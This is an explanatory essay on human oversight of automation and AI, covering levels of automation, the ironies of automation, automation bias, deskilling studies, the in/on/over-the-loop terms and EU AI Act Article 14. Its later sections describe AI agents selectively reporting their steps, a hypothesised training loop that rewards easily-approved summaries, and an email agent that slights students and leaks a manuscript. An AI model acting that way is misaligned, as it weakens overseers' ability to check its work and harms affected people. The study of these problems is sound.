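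Hawley and colleagues report Sheridan's view that the main question for designers in sharing control is which tasks to give the human and which the machine, while in trading control it is when to hand over and when to take back. Their example of trading is a Patriot air defence operator switching the system from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile. Patriot intercepted such missiles in this mode in both Gulf wars. It also engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, particularly in the second war, because it misclassified what it was tracking.

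In cars, the distinction between shared and traded control has become a practical dispute. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated it in front of their students for ten years before publishing *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022). One side favours a steering wheel that pushes gently against the driver's hands when the car drifts, so that the driver and the computer always steer together. This may do little to improve ordinary driving, but it is supposed to keep the driver involved enough to catch the computer's errors. The other side would let the car drive itself where it can and return control to the driver where it can't. The debaters agreed that trading control is better in simple surroundings and sharing it is better in moderately complex ones.

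The definitions of shared and traded control are not entirely firm. Cruise control holds the speed while the driver steers, and whether this counts as sharing depends on whether driving is one task or two. Hawley and colleagues describe shared control as control of different aspects of a system at the same time, which would make cruise control a case of sharing. For de Winter and colleagues, the driver has traded away control of the speed and still steers by hand, so control is not shared.

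### Four stages in place of one scale

A similar difficulty affects the ten levels. An operator who deals with the rising pressure has to notice it, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out, and a computer could help with any of these. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale to allow for this. They distinguished four stages of work and let each have its own level of automation:

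1. acquiring information, such as reading the sensors and picking out the readings that matter;
2. analysing it, such as forecasting when the pressure will become dangerous;
3. deciding on an action, such as closing the feed valve;
4. acting, which here means moving the valve.

One plant might fully automate the sensors and the forecast but leave the operator to decide what to do and move the valve herself. Another might give her only raw gauges, let her decide, and then move the valve by motor. A single number would not capture the difference between them. In the first plant a bad forecast could mislead her, and in the second she might not notice the problem at all.

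The gain in accuracy makes it impossible to rank some systems against each other. If one system gives a lot of help with analysis and another gives a little help with decisions, nobody can say which is more automated, because the two kinds of help have no common unit.

### What the experiments found

Researchers tested the levels mainly because they feared the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people watching a system lose awareness and skill and then suddenly have to take over. Mica Endsley and David Kaber reported an early, influential test in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a simulated control task into four functions: watching the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people did the task with the computer performing different functions, and the automation failed several times.

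When everything worked, people gained most from automation that carried out their choices for them. After a failure, they recovered less well if the computer had been doing this. Two other results were less expected. When people and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone, so sharing a task is not necessarily a safe compromise. When the computer selected the option, people had less work and understood the situation better, although performance hardly improved. This is evidence against the assumption that people lose touch with a system as soon as they stop making its decisions.

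A single experiment with thirty people cannot settle much. Later writers usually cite a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier experiments, by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial work, still relies on it for the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens recovery from failure. Onnasch and colleagues found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They defined a higher degree as a higher level, a later stage, or both.

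The experiments measured such different things that Onnasch and colleagues compared only rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked them again by result, and calculated how well the two orders agreed. A value of +1 means that the result rose with every step in automation, −1 that it fell with every step, and 0 that there was no consistent relation. The averages were as follows:

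| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They doubted the popular advice to choose a medium level of automation, since every step up seemed to add some risk. But the pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with averages of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. They concluded that where recovery matters, designers should keep people at least partly involved in deciding and acting.

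The −0.90 needs caution, however, because only two of those six experiments measured recovery, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey worked on both. The general pattern has broader support than the claim about exactly where the danger begins.

The value for recovery in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, one of the 18, is almost exactly zero, although they had reported that automated implementation made recovery worse. A ranking picks up a steady trend from less automation to more, so harm from automating one particular function could easily go undetected. This is a good argument for looking at the stages separately.

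### Critics and defenders

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports that only four of the 18 experiments behind this evidence used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the four, got worse in another, and showed no consistent relation to automation in the other two.

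Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale control room simulator. They compared four levels of automation for the operators' procedures. The level made no consistent difference to routine performance or workload. The operators' awareness of the situation improved greatly as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They say that, over twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, models of this kind have been of little use for predicting results.

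Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that engineers can get the data such predictions would need. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues published a famous list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. To use such a list to design a particular plant, engineers would need measurements of human performance under that plant's conditions. A critic observed in 1985 that these measurements did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning think this is still true, and they suspect that the concept of levels is itself flawed and that more data would not fix it.

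Some practitioners have given up on the levels too. An American working group on flight decks found that several airlines had based policies on a fixed ranking of automation levels and later revised those policies. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off independently, and many combinations are neither higher nor lower than others. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a chief software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

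The main defence came from Kaber himself, and Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their paper in reply. By their account, Kaber accepts that results from individual experiments conflict and that existing models may describe operators in complex systems poorly. He wants finer-grained models but would keep the levels in the meantime because they are convenient and researchers have nothing better to give designers. He also points to the car industry, which adopted a standard with six levels of driving automation in 2016. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that this standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, both of which affect how a car moves. They also argue that the lack of a replacement does not justify keeping a theory after 65 years of unreliable predictions.

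Wickens (2017) offers a more technical defence in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that the trade-off between routine performance and recovery can address some of Kaber's concerns about usefulness in design, once researchers simplify parts of the model and elaborate others.

Both sides have somewhat overstated the evidence. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that experienced participants escaped the lumberjack effect, but they had so few that they could hardly have detected a difference. The critics' experiment gives no result for what happens when operators have to take over after a breakdown, the half of the trade-off that should worry a plant manager most. Only one experiment with experts in their own field measured this, and it found no effect in either direction among air traffic controllers. The best summary may be that more automation can make failures harder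 to handle in simple tasks, but nobody knows how far this holds for experts doing complex ones.

The levels are easier to defend as a vocabulary. An engineer who says "level 5" tells her colleagues that the valve will not move without a person's approval, which is useful even if the number doesn't predict how well the person will perform.

### Levels and AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, users of coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software, are likely to find the middle levels of Sheridan's scale in the settings. The agent can ask before it runs each command, which is level 5, or run the commands and report afterwards, which is roughly level 7. Users can often combine the two, for example by letting the agent read any file and change files in one folder but requiring it to ask before it deletes anything. Users set these limits before the work starts, which makes them a form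 of anticipatory oversight. Because the level applies to a kind of action, it makes little sense to call a whole agent "level 7".

The levels are hard to apply when an agent takes hundreds of steps. When an agent works for an afternoon and then writes its user a paragraph about what it did, the steps it reports seem to fit level 7, because the agent acted and then informed the person. But the agent chose which steps to report. For each step it left out, the user is at level 8 if there is a log to consult and at level 9 if there isn't. Sheridan's manager faced the same problem with the staff's summaries, though there is far less to leave out of a report on a tank.

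Shneiderman (2020) objects that the scale puts human control and computer autonomy on a single line, so that more of one means less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high automation and high human control together. A coding agent can come fairly close to this. It might rewrite a thousand files in a few minutes and still let the user preview every change and undo them all with one command. A user has no such control over an agent that sends a thousand emails, because nobody can recall them. Others would drop levels altogether and ask how people and machines depend on one another. Sheridan seems not to have considered the scale strictly authoritative, and Shneiderman reports him remarking that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

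The lumberjack effect may not carry over to agents unchanged. In the experiments, people who "returned to manual" resumed a task they had learned to do by hand, usually with a few hours of training at most. A programmer who takes over from a failed agent may inherit thousands of lines of code that no person has read, and may never have known how to do the task by hand. That could well make recovery harder than it was for the students, but none of the 18 experiments tested a comparable situation.

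## Bainbridge: how automation weakens the people it relies on

A programmer who has to rescue an AI agent's unfinished code is in much the same position as the plant operators that Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper deals mainly with processes that a computer runs in normal conditions and a person takes over in abnormal ones. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". A company automates to rely less on its operators, but it then relies on them mainly when things go wrong, and by that time automation has made them worse at the job.

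### What the designer leaves to the operator

Bainbridge had two objections to the designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and wants to eliminate them. First, designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of trouble in a working plant, although the people who had figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Second, the designer leaves the operator the residual work that Rabardel later described, the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them or because they make a sensible job, so the operator may end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for any of them.

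The operator usually still has to check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it isn't. These two kinds of task correspond to monitoring and intervening in Sheridan's list.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a tank smoothly from 70 to 80 degrees with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too hard, and sends it swinging above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so someone who ran the plant by hand for ten years and then watched a computer run it for five may take over like a novice. He also can't easily tell whether the temperature is swinging because of the fault or his own adjustments. And since he takes over only when something is wrong, he needs more skill than he would on an ordinary shift.

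The operator also needs knowledge of the plant. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute. An operator in control also has a mental picture of what the plant is doing and is about to do. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency does not have that time.

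The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. She offered no data on this. The problem would be hard to notice in the early years, because a plant could do well for two decades on skills its operators had learned before automation, and its managers might attribute the good results to the computer.

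### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. In those experiments, at Cambridge, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. An alarm system therefore has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

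A more serious difficulty, according to Bainbridge, is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does it faster, he cannot follow each decision as it happens. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and human judgement is what the company had found inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her point holds where checking a decision takes the same ability as making it, but it is too strong as a general rule because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, a person can test whether a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut a key.

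She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators may have had good reason, since a person who only monitors has a very boring job with great responsibility and no chance to develop the abilities that responsibility requires.

### One error in a thousand

To illustrate the monitoring problem, suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to draft letters to customers. A reviewer reads 200 letters a day, and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. She will encounter a serious mistake about once every five working days, or 50 times in a year of 250 working days. At two minutes a letter, she spends six hours and forty minutes a day reading.

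If the mistakes fall at random, about 82% of her days contain none (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), as do more than a third of her weeks. Careful reading therefore achieves nothing on most days. She would be right 99.9% of the time if she approved every letter unread, so her manager can't tell from her accuracy whether she is paying attention. Careful reading may even seem to count against her, because if she queries just 1% of the sound letters, she makes ten needless queries a week and at most about one justified one. After a few months in which about nine in ten of her queries were wrong, she would reasonably become less suspicious.

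She also has little chance to learn. She knows about the mistakes she catches, but she hears of the others only if a customer complains, perhaps months later. She would find nothing in a fortnight 14% of the time if she caught every mistake and 37% of the time if she missed half of them, so she can infer very little about her own performance from a fortnight without finds. If the mistakes are of ten different kinds, each kind comes up about five times a year, which is hardly enough to learn what it looks like. Someone who wrote the letters herself would learn from every difficult case.

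Mackworth's half-hour figure may not apply directly to her, since letters vary and are more interesting than a pointer on a dial, but the arithmetic does not depend on how quickly she tires.

### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

Bainbridge reviewed the remedies available in 1983 and found that several recreated the same problems in another form. For example, a rare event that needs a quick response calls for an alarm, but many flashing red lights confuse people. Alarms can also fail, so she was willing to recommend adding alarms to monitor other alarms.

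Displays can show the operator what each reading should be, but an operator who has never known the computer to fail will seldom look at them, and a computer that can work out the right values could do the comparison itself. Someone who has learned to run a plant from computer displays may also be lost if they fail in an emergency, so Bainbridge thought it sensible to wire the instruments for the main readings directly. She also wondered whether a display could be too good. People remember what they have had to think about, so an operator who takes everything in at a glance may learn little about how the plant works.

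Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, the controller may open the feed valve a little further every hour to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual movements like the valve's. She also thought that when an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

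Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their skills. Managers who found this laughable would have to provide simulator practice instead. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers can only teach general strategies for such faults. Written procedures can't cover them either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to provide intelligence. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

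People often suggested keeping operators alert by giving them more to detect. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The insurance company could avoid this loss of trust if the manager added two faulty letters a day and told the reviewer about the practice, since she would then have no reason to think worse of the system that wrote the rest. She would see about eleven mistakes a week instead of one, and after a month of forty planted letters she would have a fair idea of how many she catches. But the planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, so they can't include kinds of mistakes that no one has noticed yet.

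### Losing track and giving way

Bainbridge argued mostly from earlier studies and her knowledge of industrial plants. Later experimenters tested parts of her argument directly. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, helped people and then failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. How well people understood the situation depended heavily on how much control they had over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working things out to passively taking in results. People do not forget a skill in one laboratory session, so this problem is separate from the slow decay that Bainbridge described, and retraining alone would not fix it.

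Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automatic aid instead of one's own checks, can do harm while the automation is still running. It leads people to make omission errors, where they overlook a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid's advice although other information contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured both in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong advice on another six. Skitka told the students with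 the aid that it could make mistakes, and that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. They made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%.

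Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. Judging from Skitka's figures, the aid gained them about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost them about six on the twelve where it did not. If an error on one of those twelve did more than about twice as much damage as an error on one of the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid.

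Because Skitka controlled who had the aid, the experiment is good evidence that the aid caused the missed events. But its participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and nobody's safety depended on them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested two natural precautions for real work, adding a second person and warning people about the bias. Crews of two made as many of these errors as people working alone. Training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning can teach people to question the aid's advice, but omission errors occur when the aid gives no advice.

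Doctors defer to AI systems in similar ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product would be, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. A smaller study found what Skitka calls omission errors: ten British breast-screening readers working unaided detected a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI system had missed, but only 39% when they had the system's prompts.

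Neither result proves that people are more easily misled by machines than by other people. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same bad advice misled physicians about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from endoscopists. During a colonoscopy they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

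They found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days when the system was off in the three months afterwards. This is a drop of six percentage points, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

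Even with the AI switched on, the endoscopists in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. The difference may be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with endoscopists whose skills it had already weakened. But a heavier workload or a change in patients would also lower detection rates, with or without AI, even if no one had lost any skill.

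In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the third. Among less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, because those with the lowest rates did few examinations in the third phase. The researchers did not randomize the order of the phases, so ordinary improvement with practice could have concealed a small loss.

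The two results may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is removed. If so, "deskilling" is probably the wrong word for what happened in Poland. An endoscopist used to a marker on the screen may search less carefully on a day without one, though he could still find the adenoma if he searched as he used to. Bainbridge's operators, by contrast, could no longer do the job well however hard they tried.

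Some evidence also counts against her worry about the next generation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six people, so it does little more than keep the question open. Still, a novice could plausibly learn from a system that points out what she has missed, as long as she also searches on her own.

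### Approval fatigue and the training loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that somebody has to oversee a flexible agent while it works, because nobody can test in advance everything it might do. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get something done and has to judge a long stream of plans, commands and results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They also argue that extended use of AI erodes the attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task that the user needs for oversight.

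Their clearest example is coding agents. An agent may repeatedly ask permission as it works, and after enough harmless requests the user stops looking closely at what she is approving. Mitchell and colleagues support this account of approval fatigue partly with first-hand reports from developers, one of whom calls the work "stultifying" and another of whom describes having to "babysit the outputs". They also cite a study, co-written by Passi, of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

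These accounts are good evidence that people find the work tedious, but self-reports can't establish how many harmful requests tired users let through. Mitchell and colleagues give no approval rates, and a high rate wouldn't show that users were inattentive. If 98 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 98. To measure the effect of fatigue, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and see whether users catch fewer of them as the session goes on.

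*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new data, and its slogan is stronger than its evidence. Much of that evidence is about people who use AI to do a task, as the Polish endoscopists did, so it does not isolate the effect of overseeing AI. Mitchell and colleagues would answer that the user and the overseer of an agent are now usually the same person. This is true for most coding agents but not for the reviewer at the insurance company.

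Mitchell and colleagues' most original point is that training may favour AI agents whose work users are less likely to check carefully. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, and they may judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve of what they do. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count her approval as success, training will favour agents that produce such summaries, which make careful checking less likely. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and have not shown that it is already happening. Bainbridge's chemical plant had no such loop, because it did not change in response to what the operator overlooked.

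### Better designs and more reliable machines

One reply is that good design can remove the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures themselves. Users could record their own view before they see the agent's, review related actions as a group, and regularly do the task without AI. Employers could rotate people, enforce breaks and plant known errors. Several of these measures would work even on someone too tired to notice that she is tired. But people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, and measuring a worker's attention is a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that clearer explanations and fuller logs would be enough, since a tired user has to read those too.

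The strongest support for the optimists comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, reviewed by Sánchez, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. Any automation bias among these radiologists did not cancel the benefit.

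Another randomized trial, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, had less encouraging results. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model on its own scored 92%. Sánchez's explanation, which nobody has yet tested, is that a doctor can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Having to repeat the reasoning is also what makes Bainbridge's "impossible task" really impossible, which suggests that designers should focus on making an AI system's work quick to check.

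Another reply is that the overseer's weakness doesn't matter if the machine is reliable. The insurance company's figures partly support this. With one mistake in 1,000 letters, a reviewer who catches 80% of them misses ten a year. Suppose the system improves to one mistake in 10,000, and the reviewer becomes so inattentive that she catches only 20%. She now misses four a year, so customers are better off even though her review is nearly useless. The ironies of automation are therefore a good reason not to count the reviewer as a second line of defence, but they do little to show that reliable machines should be avoided.

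The calculation gives every mistake the same weight, although four wrong letters a year may be tolerable and four explosions are not. Bainbridge thought a human operator was no use against failures that develop within seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost, and said engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

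It also assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to what the reviewer tends to miss. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about training on approvals, this assumption may fail for AI agents, because training would remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An error rate of one in 10,000 would then be less reassuring than it sounds, since the reviewer would be least likely to catch the mistakes that remained.

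## Policy: in the loop, on the loop and meaningful human control

Legislators and military planners usually specify where a human overseer stands in relation to a machine's decisions, but seldom how well the overseer has to perform. They describe the overseer's position using the control-engineering idea of a loop, in which a machine senses its surroundings, decides, acts and then senses the result. A rule can require a person somewhere on that loop.

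### In, on and over the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until she decides or approves. She is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while she watches and can stop or correct it. She is *over the loop* if she sets the system's goals and limits before it starts and leaves the individual actions to it.

| Arrangement | When the person decides | What the system does if she falls asleep |
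|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Before each action | Waits |
| On the loop | While the system acts, or soon after | Carries on unchecked |
| Over the loop | Before the work starts, and again when she reviews it | Carries on within the limits she set |
| Out of the loop | Never | Carries on as it would have anyway |

On Sheridan's scale, a person is in the loop up to level 5. She is on the loop at level 6, where the computer acts unless she objects in time, and at level 7 if she can still reverse what it did. In policy, "out of the loop" means the person has no part in the decision, whereas in the psychologists' out-of-the-loop problem she still has a job to do.

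The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" spread through debates about weapons. The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that people would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". A wider public met the terms in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets by themselves. It sorted robotic weapons into those that attack only on a human command, those that attack under an operator who can override them, and those that attack without any human input. Human Rights Watch described this division as common, so it did not invent the terms.

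A Pentagon directive of the same year counted every weapon with a person on the loop as autonomous, calling it a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Human Rights Watch itself called an on-the-loop weapon "fully autonomous" only if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively absent.

Weapons already in service show why it wanted that exception. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, recommends a response to an operator, who is only barely in the loop because she has to decide almost instantly whether to fire. C-RAM, an American gun system, destroys incoming rockets and mortar shells. P. W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, says that its operator has only a veto and half a second to use it. People need about a quarter of a second just to react to a light, which leaves her about another quarter of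 a second to judge whether the computer is wrong. Singer adds that few operators are willing to use the veto.

At the time Human Rights Watch described it, South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Its owners could apparently take the person out of the loop by changing a setting. Labels such as "in the loop" describe who has authority over an action, but not whether that person has the time and knowledge to use it.

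The term "over the loop" is more recent, and engineers introduced it with AI systems in mind. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a classification by Singh and Szajnfarber. Two of the paper's four authors had earlier described much the same role as a special case of being on the loop, so writers do not yet agree on what to call the role.

### Forty emails an hour

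Baum and colleagues apply these arrangements to an imaginary AI agent that handles a research-group leader's work email. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, books meetings, turns down minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour.

Suppose a system answers 40 pieces of mail an hour and its reviewer needs two minutes to check each reply. Checking every reply takes 80 minutes for each hour the system runs, so at the end of an eight-hour day she still has two hours and 40 minutes of checking left. She could keep up by spending only 90 seconds on each reply and doing nothing else all day, but then there would be little reason to automate the replies.

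The group leader could instead go on the loop and watch the emails as they pass, but a stop button would not recall those already sent. Worse, as Baum and colleagues point out, the harm may not lie in any single email. The agent declines one student's request for a meeting because the slot is taken, and another because it came at short notice. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most refusals fall on students, because they tend to ask late while journalists and collaborators book ahead. The group leader would be appalled, since she considers supervising students central to her job. In a second example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a good reason to ask for it, and the confidential work is soon circulating widely.

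Baum and colleagues conclude that close watching defeats the purpose of having an agent, while checking overall patterns is too coarse and comes too late. The second claim is a little too strong. A weekly count of refusals by type of correspondent would reveal the students' problem after a few days, when an apology and some new appointments could still fix it. But a count would not help retrieve a manuscript, and nobody would think to count refusals this way unless she already had the students in mind.

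If she goes over the loop, she can tell the agent beforehand never to refuse a student without asking her and never to send out unpublished work. If these rules apply to three of the 40 items, she spends six minutes an hour on approvals. She is then in the loop for those three items and over it for the other 37. Most workable arrangements for agents are probably such mixtures, so a policy that demands "a human in the loop" means little unless it specifies which actions need a human's approval.

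### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight and uses none of these phrases. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

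- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires the provider to make all of this possible, but does not require the overseer to do it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also suspend a system when it has reason to think the system may present a risk of the kind the act defines.

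Someone on the loop could meet everything on the list. Article 14 requires people in the loop only for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. A deployer of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which removes it from some of the cases where a false match could do the most damage.

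The act also includes an element of the over-the-loop arrangement. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage from the start of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

These requirements would probably not apply to the research-group leader's email agent, because the act does not class sorting one's own correspondence as a high-risk use. It does class filtering job applications as high-risk, so the same software could come under Article 14 if a company offered it for recruitment.

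No provider has to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

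One reason for the delay is that the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the high-risk standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Providers therefore still have no official standard to consult on what "effectively" means in Article 14.

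### What counts as effective

Gaube and colleagues proposed a definition of oversight after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They judge oversight effective if it reduces harm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead lists things an overseer must be able to do. These abilities are easier to inspect, but an overseer can have them and still fail to prevent harm, for example by not pressing a stop button in time.

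The Dagstuhl group distinguishes three ways for oversight to be effective, each more demanding than the last:

1. In a *handover*, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. The email agent might come across a legal threat and pass it to the group leader.
2. In *error detection*, she notices that something is wrong although the system has not flagged it, for example that a polite draft promises money she does not have.
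3. In *synergy*, she corrects the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is the hardest to achieve because the overseer's own mistakes count against it. The physicians who used GPT-4 fell well short of it, since they did worse than the model did alone. A rule that only requires a human to have the final word is satisfied both in this case and when the human improves the result.

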